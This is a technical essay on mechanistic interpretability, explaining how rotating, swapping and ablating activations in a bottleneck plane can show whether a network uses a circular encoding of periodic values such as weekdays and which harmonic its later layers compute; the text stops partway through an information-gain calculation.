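# Causal intervention on bottleneck activations to identify the periodic functions a network computes

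## Circles in activations, and why finding one is not enough

Causal intervention on activations tests how a neural network arrives at its output. An experimenter changes some of the numbers inside the network while it runs and compares the new output with the old one. The method can be used to study quantities that repeat, such as the day of the week or the remainder left by a division. Some networks store a quantity like this as an angle on a circle. Seeing the circle is fairly easy, but it is harder to show that the network relies on it for its answers and to determine what the network computes from the angle.

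A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and outputs a new list. These numbers are called activations, and they change with every input. If a layer has 768 activations, each input corresponds to a point in a 768-dimensional space. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is the predicted label. Editing the activations can shift the logits substantially without changing the label, so an experimenter who counts only changed labels will miss some effects.

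### A weekday as an angle

A function f is periodic if its values repeat at a fixed interval P, called the period, so that f(x + P) = f(x) for every x. For example, the day of the week is a periodic function of the number of days that have passed, with period 7. If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, Friday is 4. To find the day five days after Friday, we add 4 + 5 = 9 and take the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 2, or Wednesday. Arithmetic that keeps only the remainder is called modular arithmetic, and this sum is written 4 + 5 ≡ 2 (mod 7).

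Two numbers are enough to store the weekday. Call the day d and use the pair

(r cos(2πkd/7), r sin(2πkd/7)),

which is a point at distance r (the radius) from the centre of a circle, at an angle of k × d × 360/7 degrees. The whole number k is the frequency: how many times the angle goes round the circle while the days go through one week. At frequency 1 neighbouring days stand 51.4 degrees apart and follow each other in calendar order. At frequency 2 they stand 102.9 degrees apart, and the week goes round twice.

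| Day | d | Angle at frequency 1 | Angle at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 102.9° |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | 205.7° |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | 308.6° |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | 51.4° |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | 154.3° |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 257.1° |

Both columns use the same seven points, with the names in different places. Going round the frequency-2 circle from Monday, the next point is Friday, then Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday and Thursday. In either layout, adding five days means rotating by five steps, where a step is the angle from one day to the next. Full turns return to the same point, so the result is the sum modulo 7. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same account of a small network that adds modulo 113, where 55 steps followed by 71 steps end at the point for 13.

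Frequency 2 gives each weekday its own point on the circle because 2 and 7 have no common factor. With twelve months, however, frequency 2 puts consecutive months 60 degrees apart, so January and July fall on the same point. A network can still distinguish them by storing the month at several frequencies, each in its own plane (a two-dimensional subspace of the activations). *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports this arrangement in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In embeddings built from 17 million words and word pieces of Wikipedia text, the median step per month was 31 degrees in one plane and 66 in another, close to the ideal values of 30 and 60.

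Points on circles in real networks are unevenly spaced. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44.3 to 59.8 degrees between neighbouring weekdays in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A turn of 51.4 degrees, one seventh of a circle, would therefore usually land near the next day's point rather than on it.

### What a circle is evidence of

A circle in the activations can arise from word statistics alone, so it is not strong evidence that the network does modular arithmetic on it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, using simple word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near one another. In ordinary text, the chance that two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues proved that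 if it depends only on that distance, the embeddings must consist of cosine and sine pairs at whole-number frequencies, which form circles. If the association also falls off exponentially with distance, the radius of each circle is proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)), where n is the frequency and σ sets how slowly the association fades, so the frequency-1 circle is the largest. In embeddings of moderate size, the ring of months remained even after they deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together.

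Nobody trained those models to add months, and they have no later layers that could do it. So we should expect roughly a circle in any model that has learned the statistics of text, whether or not the model calculates with it.

Studies of larger models also show that finding a circle is not enough. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave three language models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of a day and a duration from one to seven. GPT-2 has a clear weekday circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, when random guessing would get about 7. A model can also succeed at the task without rotating around its circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B has weekday and month circles but does the addition in base 10.

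Tests that go beyond observing circles are recent. Researchers first saw circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and worked out how those networks used them to calculate. Engels and colleagues then edited circles in large language models and, as far as they knew, were the first to find circular representations of concepts in such models that causally affected the answer.

### Bottlenecks, built in and discovered

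How much we can conclude from editing activations depends on whether the information needed for an output has to pass through them. A bottleneck is a layer, or a subspace of a layer, with few dimensions through which that information passes. Some networks are designed to have one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the concept-bottleneck model among the designs meant to be interpretable from the start. Such a network has to express its input as a short list of named concepts and compute its answer from that list. If a layer has only two dimensions and no connection skips past it, the later layers get all their information about the input from those two activations, so replacing both replaces all of that information.

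Large language models have no layer like that. Nearly all of them are transformers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes, each transformer layer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. What an early layer writes can persist through many later ones. The list has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a weekday circle found in it lies in a single plane. The remaining dimensions (the complement) may hold a second copy of the weekday that later layers can also use, which would give the network a backup path. Calling the plane a bottleneck is therefore a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

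At the weekday's position in the prompt, Engels and colleagues set the circle to the ideal point for a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. This prevented any backup copy of the original day in that activation from interfering. If the answer changes as predicted, the circle is sufficient to convey which day it is. But the result is weaker evidence about the unedited network, where the answer might normally depend mostly on a backup path. Leaving the rest of the activation alone keeps the network closer to its ordinary state but makes a failed edit hard to interpret, so neither choice is better in general.

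A narrow layer doesn't entirely remove the difficulty either. If it has eight dimensions and the experimenter edits a plane, the remaining six can hold a backup just as well as six dimensions of a wide layer can. But the unedited dimensions of a narrow layer are few enough to search.

### Probes, ablation, interchange and rotation

A probe is a small model that learns to decode some quantity from activations. To find the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe whose target for each day was the frequency-1 point in the table above, with radius 1. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but a flexible enough probe can also fit noise. To check for this, Barez and colleagues describe a control in which the experimenter trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts the resulting accuracy from that of the original probe.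 Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have sometimes taken good probe performance to indicate how the original model does its task. That inference can be wrong. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), a probe of BERT, an early transformer, could tell whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90 per cent accuracy in every layer past the input embeddings, yet editing that information changed the model's behaviour only in the middle layers.

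Ablation replaces part of an activation with zero or an average, so that it no longer carries anything specific to the input. For an evenly spaced weekday circle, the average of the seven points is the centre, which is equally far from every day. If the answers get worse, something in the plane mattered, but it may not have been the weekday, since ablating the plane also removes whatever else was stored there. If the answers stay the same, that does not establish that the information is unused, because redundant copies can preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues point out. Ablation also reveals very little about which function the network computes. Networks that use the angle to compute different periodic functions will fail in much the same way at the centre of the circle.

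An interchange intervention takes part of the activation from one input and puts it in the same place in the run on another. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out an early version in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), and in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extended it from individual neurons to subspaces at any orientation, which is what a discovered plane requires. If h is the activation being edited, h′ the activation from the other input, and R a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane, the new activation is

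h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh).

Suppose the prompt asks what day is two days after Monday, and the experimenter replaces the activation's component in the plane with the one from a prompt about Thursday. If the later layers use this plane to determine the starting day, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. Getting this predicted wrong answer is much better evidence that the layers use the plane than a general loss of accuracy would be.

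Interchange can also reveal information that a probe can barely decode. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a transformer that counts shapes in images. They replaced a shape's activation in a one-shape image with the same shape's activation from a two-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, although a probe could recover the count there only poorly. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the shapes' activations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping those activations had no effect. The paper usefully distinguishes information that is present from information that is used. However, interchange can only test activations that some input produces. Seven weekdays give only seven angles, or small clusters around them, and many different functions agree at seven points.

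A rotation intervention turns the activation by a chosen angle inside the plane, leaves the complement unchanged and runs the rest of the network. If (x, y) is the point's position measured from the centre of the circle, a turn by φ gives

(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ).

The turn must be made about the centre to keep the radius the same, because a turn about any other point would change the radius as well as the angle. The experimenter chooses φ, so the edit can trace the output all the way round the circle, which makes it informative about the function. Suppose the prompt about two days from Monday is used again, with a turn of 51.4 degrees. By the table, the stored day becomes Tuesday if the frequency is 1 and Friday if it is 2, so the predicted answers are Thursday and Sunday. These predictions are derived from the table and are not experimental results. A turn of 25 degrees would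 put the activation between two days, and Gupta and colleagues found that natural text leaves those gaps in Llama's ring unoccupied. A network's response to an activation it never normally produces may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

### Three questions for the evidence

Someone who claims that a network computes a periodic function from a stored angle needs to establish that the activations have periodic structure, that later layers use it, and which function of the angle those layers compute. A probe or a plot can show the periodic structure, but testing whether later layers use it requires an ablation or an interchange, with some attention to backup paths.

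The third question is the hardest to answer by ordinary observation, as a short derivation shows. Suppose the later layers compute cos(mθ) from the bottleneck, where θ is the stored angle. Call this function the readout and m its harmonic, the number of times the readout repeats as the angle goes once round the circle. If the network stores the weekday d at frequency k, then θ = 2πkd/7 and the readout equals cos(2πkmd/7), which depends only on the product of k and m. A network that stores the day at frequency 1 and has a readout of harmonic 2 therefore gives the same output, for every day of the week, as one that stores it at frequency 2 and has a readout of harmonic 1.

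No set of prompts can distinguish those two networks by their answers. A plot of the plane shows whether neighbouring days are 51 or 103 degrees apart, and one could then divide to get m. But the division is valid only if the later layers take the day solely from that plane, which a plot can't show. The experimenter therefore has to change the angle inside the network while keeping the weekday in the prompt the same.

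## What a rotation of the bottleneck should do to the output

For each candidate readout, we can predict how a rotation should change the output, then check which prediction the network matches. The predictions hold only if the edit changes the angle and nothing else.

### The edit, step by step

Write h for the activation, μ for the centre of the circle, and R, as before, for the matrix whose two columns span the plane. To turn the activation by an angle δ:

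1. Subtract the centre, which gives h − μ.
2. Project onto the plane. The two coordinates are z = Rᵀ(h − μ), and the part outside the plane, the complement, is q = (h − μ) − Rz.
3. Turn z by δ, using the formula given earlier for a point (x, y), and call the result z′.
4. Add everything back: h′ = μ + Rz′ + q.

The turn does not alter the length of z, and q comes back as it was.

If the centre of rotation is off by a distance e within the plane, a turn of δ puts the edited point 2e sin(δ/2) away from its target, which is e for a turn of 60 degrees and 2e for a half-turn. In language models this error can be large. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and found that points for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of a radius apart. For each excerpt, they then substituted the other six weekdays and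 subtracted the mean of the seven variants, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter had therefore come from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. If we treat that shift as independent of the remaining scatter, it is about 0.6 of a radius. A 60-degree turn about one centre for all texts would therefore typically miss by two-thirds of the distance between neighbouring days.

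The mean of the seven variants solves the problem by giving each text its own centre. In their steering experiments, Gupta and colleagues instead subtracted the average point for the prompt's own day from the target point on the ring and added the difference to the activation, which leaves the shift from the text in place. The two methods give the same result if the ring is a perfect circle.

The columns of R also have to be orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length 1, or the formula distorts the circle. If the two directions have length 1 but are 60 degrees apart, an intended turn of 90 degrees takes a point at distance 1 along the first direction and turns it 120 degrees, leaving it at distance 0.5. A point at distance 1 at right angles to the first direction turns 79 degrees and ends at distance 1.32. This mistake is easy to make with directions that come from probes. Feucht and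 colleagues fitted one probe to the sine of an angle and another to the cosine, which doesn't ensure that the two directions are perpendicular. The experimenter can replace them with an orthonormal pair that spans the same plane.

The word "rotation" has another use in this literature. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, a small network rotates two yes-or-no inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes them across two neurons. Swapping one neuron's value between runs on different inputs gives the wrong result, but the swap works if the experimenter describes the activations in axes rotated back by 20 degrees. This change of axes only changes the coordinates. The method undoes it after the swap, so the activation is unchanged if nothing is swapped.

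### Why the radius should stay the same

The radius can carry information separate from the angle. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. Evenly balanced wording produced points 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than wording that clearly indicated one day. An edit that rotated a point and also moved it inwards would therefore change the apparent certainty as well as the day.

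In small networks the radius can depend on the inputs in an exact way. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied transformers trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. These networks first average the circle points of the two numbers. If each number n sits at angle ωn, the average is

cos(ω(a − b)/2) × (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

The direction of the average of a and b on the circle depends on their sum, and its length depends on their difference. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre, so rotating it has no effect. More generally, a rotation by δ moves a point at radius r by 2r sin(δ/2), so inputs with a small radius are weak tests. Pooling them with the other inputs will lead an experimenter to underestimate how much the network relies on the plane.

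An edit can preserve the radius and still set every input to the same angle. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, Angular Steering, which replaces the component in the plane with one of equal length at a chosen angle. The paper notes that this collapses all activations onto one direction regardless of the input. If later layers use the angle, all inputs should then give the answer for the chosen angle. This is a legitimate test, but an edit that simply pushed the network towards saying "Thursday" would also pass it whenever Thursday was the target. A rotation by δ preserves the differences between inputs, so the predicted result is a different new answer for each old one, which a general push towards a particular word could not produce.

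### Cyclic labels: the derived prediction

Suppose a network stores one of p values at frequency k, so that the value y has the angle 2πky/p. A turn of

δ = 2πks/p

gives the angle 2πk(y + s)/p, which belongs to the value s places further on. If later layers take the value only from this plane, every answer y should become y + s modulo p. The same holds if the network goes on to add something, as in "two days after Monday", because the starting day and the answer shift together.

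A rotation can be slightly off and still produce the predicted output. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies a small transformer trained to add modulo P and finds that it gives each candidate answer c a logit of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/P. This logit is largest when c equals a + b modulo P. Rotating by δ changes it to cos(w(a + b − c) + δ), so the candidate whose point is nearest the rotated angle has the largest logit, and the output changes halfway between two points. With seven values, the rotation can be off by up to 25.7 degrees before the prediction fails, but with 113 values it can be off by only 1.6 degrees. The gaps in Llama's weekday ring are uneven, but a one-step rotation would still land within about 8 degrees of the next day's average point, which is close enough for a readout of this form.

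The experimenter can also use the rotation to find an unknown frequency, as in the earlier example where one-seventh of a circle led from Monday to either Tuesday or Friday. At frequency k, that rotation should shift the day by the s that satisfies ks ≡ 1 (mod 7), which is five days when k = 3. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 trace the same circles as 3, 2 and 1, but in the opposite direction. The order of the two columns of R determines which way a positive angle turns, so the experimenter has to establish that direction from the data before making the prediction.

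Rotating the bottleneck by one step need not add 1 to the output. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) analysed a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112. Nguyen concluded from the network's weights and neuron activations that it stores these exponents as angles. A coherent rotation by one step should therefore multiply the answer y by 3. An experimenter who expected y + 1 would count almost every output as wrong, even if the network was using its circles to compute the answer.

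### The success rate and its chance level

The natural score is the share of edits after which the network's answer is the predicted one, y + s modulo p. *Finding Alignments* and Feucht and colleagues use the equivalent score for swaps, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the hypothesised algorithm agree. If the model makes mistakes, y should be its own unedited answer, or the experimenter should keep only the prompts it gets right, so that its ordinary errors do not count against the hypothesis. This matters for weekdays because Mistral 7B, one of the language models that Engels and colleagues edited, answered only 31 of their 49 weekday prompts correctly.

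An edited network that picks among the p answers at random scores 1/p on average, or about 14 per cent for weekdays. A network that always gives the same answer after the edit also scores 1/p, provided the test covers every starting value and every shift from 1 to p − 1 equally. A network that ignores the plane scores zero because the edit doesn't change its answers. A score near 1/p therefore suggests that the edit did damage, while a score near zero suggests that it had no effect. If some answers are more common than others, either figure may be wrong, and the experimenter should estimate the chance score by shuffling the predictions among the inputs.

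Engels and colleagues scored their circle edits by the difference between the logits of the original and target answers. This difference also captures shifts too small to change the predicted answer.

### Binary labels: deriving the flip rate

Many tasks have only two labels. Suppose the label is "yes" when cos(mθ) is positive and "no" when it is negative, where m is the harmonic, and suppose the inputs' angles spread evenly round the circle. A turn by δ adds mδ to mθ. The cosine changes sign at two opposite points of its cycle, so an input changes label if its mθ lies less than mδ short of one of them. For mδ up to π, these inputs fill two arcs of length mδ out of a full circle of 2π. The flip rate is therefore

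2mδ / 2π = mδ/π for δ between 0 and π/m.

The rate of label changes reaches 1 at a rotation of δ = π/m. With a larger rotation, some inputs pass both points where the label changes and get their old label back, so the rate falls as 2 − mδ/π and returns to zero at 2π/m, after which the pattern repeats.

| Harmonic m | Flip rate at 60° | Flip rate at 180° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
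| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1 |

A half-turn is the largest change one can make at a fixed radius, yet a readout of an even harmonic, such as harmonic 2, should give exactly the same label after it, while a readout of an odd harmonic should always give the opposite label. If the edit merely broke the network and made its labels random, about half would flip, which matches neither prediction.

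These rates assume two equally common labels. If only a quarter of each cycle is labelled "yes", the flip rate never exceeds a half. They also assume many angles. With the seven weekdays at frequency 1, a 60-degree turn under harmonic 1 flips two days in seven, or 29 per cent instead of 33. The cosine's starting point doesn't affect the flip rate when the angles are evenly spread, so the flip rate can be used to identify the harmonic but not the position of the "yes" region on the circle.

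### Aliasing

In the table, harmonics 1 and 5 have the same flip rates, and so do 2 and 4. Testing every multiple of 60 degrees would not distinguish the harmonics in either pair. A turn of 60j degrees, where j is a whole number, adds 60jm degrees to mθ under harmonic m and 360j − 60jm degrees under harmonic 6 − m. Once full circles are removed, the two amounts differ only in sign, and the flip rate is the same for a shift in either direction. When different harmonics predict the same result at every angle tested, this is called aliasing. It also affects higher harmonics, such as 7 and 11, which match 1 and 5.

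If every turn is a multiple of 1/N of a circle, harmonics m, N − m and N + m all give the same flip rates, just as a high note becomes indistinguishable from a low one when a sound wave is sampled too rarely. Repeating the experiment on more inputs makes each rate more precise but doesn't separate the harmonics, which requires a different angle. Here a single turn of 36 degrees would be enough, with predicted rates of 0.2 and 1 for harmonics 1 and 5, and 0.4 and 0.8 for harmonics 2 and 4.

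### Recovering the harmonics from a fine sweep

When there is no short list of candidates, the experimenter can turn the activation through many evenly spaced angles and record a logit at each. A Fourier transform splits the resulting curve into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn, and gives the strength of each. If g₀, g₁, …, g₍N−1₎ are the logits after turns of 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on of a circle, the strength of harmonic m is

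Aₘ = (2/N) |Σⱼ gⱼ e^(−2πimj/N)|.

Rotating the bottleneck through N angles identifies harmonics below N/2, provided the readout contains none above that. Six angles are enough for harmonics 1 and 2, and 100 are enough for harmonics up to 49.

The input's own angle θ shifts the curve without changing its shape, so the strength of each harmonic should be the same for every input at a given radius, and we can average the strengths across inputs. We can also check the phases. Between two inputs, the phase of harmonic m should differ by m times the difference in their stored angles. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the curve looked periodic because of a fault in the edit.

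The Fourier transform works better on logits than on flip rates. Even when the readout is a pure cosine with harmonic m, the flip rate derived above is a triangle wave, which also contains odd multiples of m. The component at 3m has one-ninth the amplitude of the one at m, so an experimenter who transformed the flip rates of a network with harmonic 1 could mistakenly report a weak harmonic 3.

### Angles between the data points

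Most angles in a fine sweep are ones that no input produces. The sweep includes them because they can distinguish readouts that agree on all seven weekdays, as cos θ, cos 6θ and cos 8θ do. Only editing the activations can test whether the network computes the simplest of these functions, as we might expect.

Engels and colleagues swept the activation in layer 5 of Mistral 7B through 100 angles and 21 radii, from the centre to twice the normal radius. They averaged out the rest of the activation and recorded which day had the highest logit. They concluded that the starting day is encoded in the angle. Recording only the top day shows where the boundaries between answers lie, but a curve of logits would reveal more about the function.

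Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tracked the probabilities of all seven days in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven answers in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, and moved between pairs of days in 50 steps. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line between the same endpoints, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some of their tasks unrelated words became more likely than any valid answer near the midpoint. This may be because, on an ideal circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday comes within 22 per cent of the radius from the centre, where the angle changes fast and no day is much closer than the others.

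But layer 28 is close to the output, and Gupta and colleagues got a different result when they edited the same model at layer 2. As they moved the weekday round the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, whereas at layer 28 it changed smoothly. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each weekday. The layers in between seem to pull an intermediate angle towards the nearest day. Part of the pattern came from the logits of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded those logits.

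This bears on how one should interpret the Fourier transform. Suppose the later layers shift θ slightly towards the nearest day, to θ − ε sin 7θ with ε small, and then compute the cosine. To a first approximation the readout is

cos θ + (ε/2)(cos 6θ − cos 8θ).

The sweep would show harmonics 6 and 8 as well as 1. On the seven real weekdays the two extra terms cancel exactly, so they don't affect any answer the network gives in ordinary use. They would reflect how the network handles angles that ordinary inputs never produce, and it would be a mistake to list them among the functions of the weekday that it computes.

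The angles between weekdays may not mean anything to the model. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the point towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle also stored the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but found that it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, and that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When they moved the weekday's point halfway to its neighbour in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the point the same distance in a direction that lies outside the circle and does separate early from late changed the prediction by one to two hours. This evidence suggests that Llama's weekday angle does not store the hour.

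Rotating the bottleneck still risks relying on activations that the network never normally produces. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) cites earlier work in which replaced activations had illusory effects or fell outside the model's natural distribution. Rotations by whole steps stay closer to activations the network produced in training, so they are a useful complement to a fine sweep of angles.

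### When several planes carry the same value

So far a single plane has determined the answer, but networks trained on modular addition usually spread the value over several frequencies. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains why. A slow circle produces a rather flat curve that peaks at the answer. A faster circle makes the peak sharper but also creates several peaks, and circles at different speeds share only the peak at the correct answer. In Nguyen's corresponding formula, the logit of each candidate is a sum of cosines, one for each frequency. The cosines all equal 1 at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

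A small case shows what this does to a rotation test. Take p = 7, frequencies 1 and 2 with equal weight, and a correct answer of 0. The logit of candidate c is

cos(2πc/7) + cos(4πc/7).

Either frequency alone would put the correct answer ahead of its closest rival by 0.38. Together they give it a lead, or margin, of 1.60. Now turn the first plane by one step, 51.4 degrees, and leave the second alone. The first plane now favours 1 while the second still favours 0. These are calculated logits, not measurements from a trained network:

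| Candidate | Unedited | First plane turned | Both planes turned coherently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −1.12 | −1.80 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −1.12 |

The answer is still 0, but the margin has dropped from 1.60 to 0.85. Half of every logit comes from the first plane, so anyone who looked only at labels would wrongly conclude that the network ignores it. If the weights differ, a one-step turn of the first plane changes the answer from 0 to 1 only when that plane has more than 3.2 times the weight of the second. A plane could therefore supply three-quarters of the total weight without a one-step turn changing the label.

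Larger turns of the first plane are no easier to interpret. After two steps the answer is 3, which neither plane alone would give, because 3 is next to the first plane's point for 2 and the second plane's point for 0. Turning the first plane alone produces the predicted answer for two of the six possible shifts. That is well above chance but far below what we would expect if this plane alone determined the answer.

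A coherent turn moves every plane to the same new value. For a shift of s, the plane at frequency k must turn by 2πks/p, so here the first plane turns by 51.4 degrees and the second by 102.9. The answer becomes 1, with the full margin of 1.60. Turning both planes by 51.4 degrees would also give the answer 1, but with a margin of only 0.38, so checking only the label would miss the mistake. *Knowledge as Orbit* (2026) builds the coherent turn into a network, where one matrix turns each plane at its own whole-number frequency and each application moves the network to the next image in a collection. Because the frequencies are whole numbers, the planes return to their starting points together after one full cycle.

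Feucht and colleagues edited several planes together in Llama-3.1-8B. In each plane, they measured the radius and set the angle to the one for a chosen sum, but they had to multiply the radius by ten to get their reported results. They take this as a sign that the edited features may not fully override what the later layers compute. Because the edit also changed the radius, its success is weaker evidence about the angle alone than a coherent rotation at the normal radius would be.

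The weights can also change from input to input. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each frequency's contribution to the logits is scaled by |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so a plane that dominates for one pair of numbers may contribute almost nothing for another. The later layers of these networks also double the stored angle, so a rotation by δ before the doubling should become a rotation by 2δ after it.

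Later layers can even undo a rotation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports rotating a narrow subspace once, early in several language models. The measured angle rose above 100 degrees at the edited layer, but in the dense models, which use all their weights for every input, it was back within about a degree of its ordinary value by the second-to-last layer. To avoid this, the researchers applied the rotation about 70 per cent of the way through the network and repeated it for every word the model generated, with a random subspace of equal size as a control. The label can therefore stay the same after a single early rotation even if the network uses the plane. A drop in the margin is better evidence of use, provided that moving the activation equally far in a random plane doesn't cause the same drop.

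## Choosing interventions that separate the hypotheses

An edit can distinguish two hypotheses only if they predict different outputs for it. If both predict a positive label, for example, observing that label supports them equally.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turned this rule into a procedure in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. The experimenter starts with a list of hypotheses and keeps those that fit the system's ordinary behaviour. The experimenter then runs an edit for which at least two of the remaining hypotheses predict different results, discards those that predicted wrongly, and repeats this until no permitted edit separates the rest. If the true hypothesis was on the list, the remaining hypotheses agree with it on every permitted edit.

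Researchers tried the procedure on networks that classify images of three coloured digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones. But when the researchers changed a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape in 26 per cent of cases. More images of the original kind could not have revealed this difference. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify whether a network was responding to shape or hue.

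### Edits that should change nothing

The hypothesis that later layers ignore the plane is easy to leave off the list. A half-turn leaves the label unchanged if later layers read harmonic 2, but also if they ignore the plane. If the hypothesis under test predicts no change for half of the edits, its predictions will be correct for at least 50 per cent of the edits even if the network ignores the plane.

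Edits that should leave the label unchanged are still useful as specificity controls. Under harmonic 2, a 90-degree turn should always flip the label. If it did so by damaging the network, we would expect the half-turn, which moves the activation further, to change some labels too. Once the 90-degree turn has shown that the plane affects the label, an unchanged label after the half-turn is therefore evidence against damage. The experimenter should report the success rates for the two kinds of edit separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on the edits that should change the label.

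A backup path can also keep the label unchanged after an edit to the plane, a case of what *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls overdetermination. If editing either the plane or the backup path alone leaves the label unchanged, but editing both changes it, the network can use either one.

### Two turns that identify a harmonic

Suppose an input's stored angle θ is 10 degrees, and the label is positive when cos(mθ) is positive. The candidates are m = 1, 2 and 3. The values below are calculated from the formula, not measured in a network.

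| Hypothesis | No turn (10°) | Turn of 60° (70°) | Turn of 100° (110°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ | +0.98 | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| cos 2θ | +0.94 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| cos 3θ | +0.87 | −0.87 | +0.87 |
| Plane ignored | positive | positive | positive |

All three readouts give a positive label at first. The label stays positive after the 60-degree turn only if m = 1, and after the 100-degree turn only if m = 3, so the two turns together identify m. They also reveal a network that ignores the plane, because its label stays positive after both turns, which none of the three harmonics would produce.

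Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no outcomes, separating C groups of hypotheses takes at least log₂ C edits, rounded up, in the worst case. Telling three or four hypotheses apart therefore takes at least two edits in the worst case.

Smaller turns are less useful here. Any turn of less than 20 degrees forwards or 40 degrees backwards leaves all three readouts positive. A turn of 30 degrees makes only cos 3θ negative, so it could replace the 100-degree turn while moving the point about a third as far. By default, Khanzadeh and colleagues choose the separating edit that departs least from the observed state, and by that standard the 30-degree turn is better. However, it puts the point at 40 degrees, only 5 degrees from where cos 2θ changes sign, while the 100-degree turn leaves a 20-degree margin. In a language model, where the points for a single weekday scatter widely, the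 larger turn is probably safer.

The two turns can also leave an experimenter confident in a wrong answer. A readout of harmonic 5 gives the same three labels as a readout of harmonic 1, so an experimenter who had considered only harmonics 1 to 3 would report m = 1. Khanzadeh and colleagues found a similar problem when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate hypothesis relied on. The certificates could then be invalid without warning, but twenty additional random interventions refuted 69 per cent of them. In our example, cos θ and cos 5θ have opposite signs at 40 per cent of angles, so five random turns would miss the mistake only about 8 per cent of the time.

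### Expected information gain

When several edits could separate some of the hypotheses, we can compare them by expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. For deterministic hypotheses, which predict a definite outcome for every edit, it equals the entropy of the split in their predictions:

−Σ P(g) log₂ P(g),

where P(g) is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict outcome g. The following figures are derivations from this formula.

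With three equally likely harmonics, identifying the right one takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The 60-degree turn splits them one against two, which gives

−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) = 0.918 bits.

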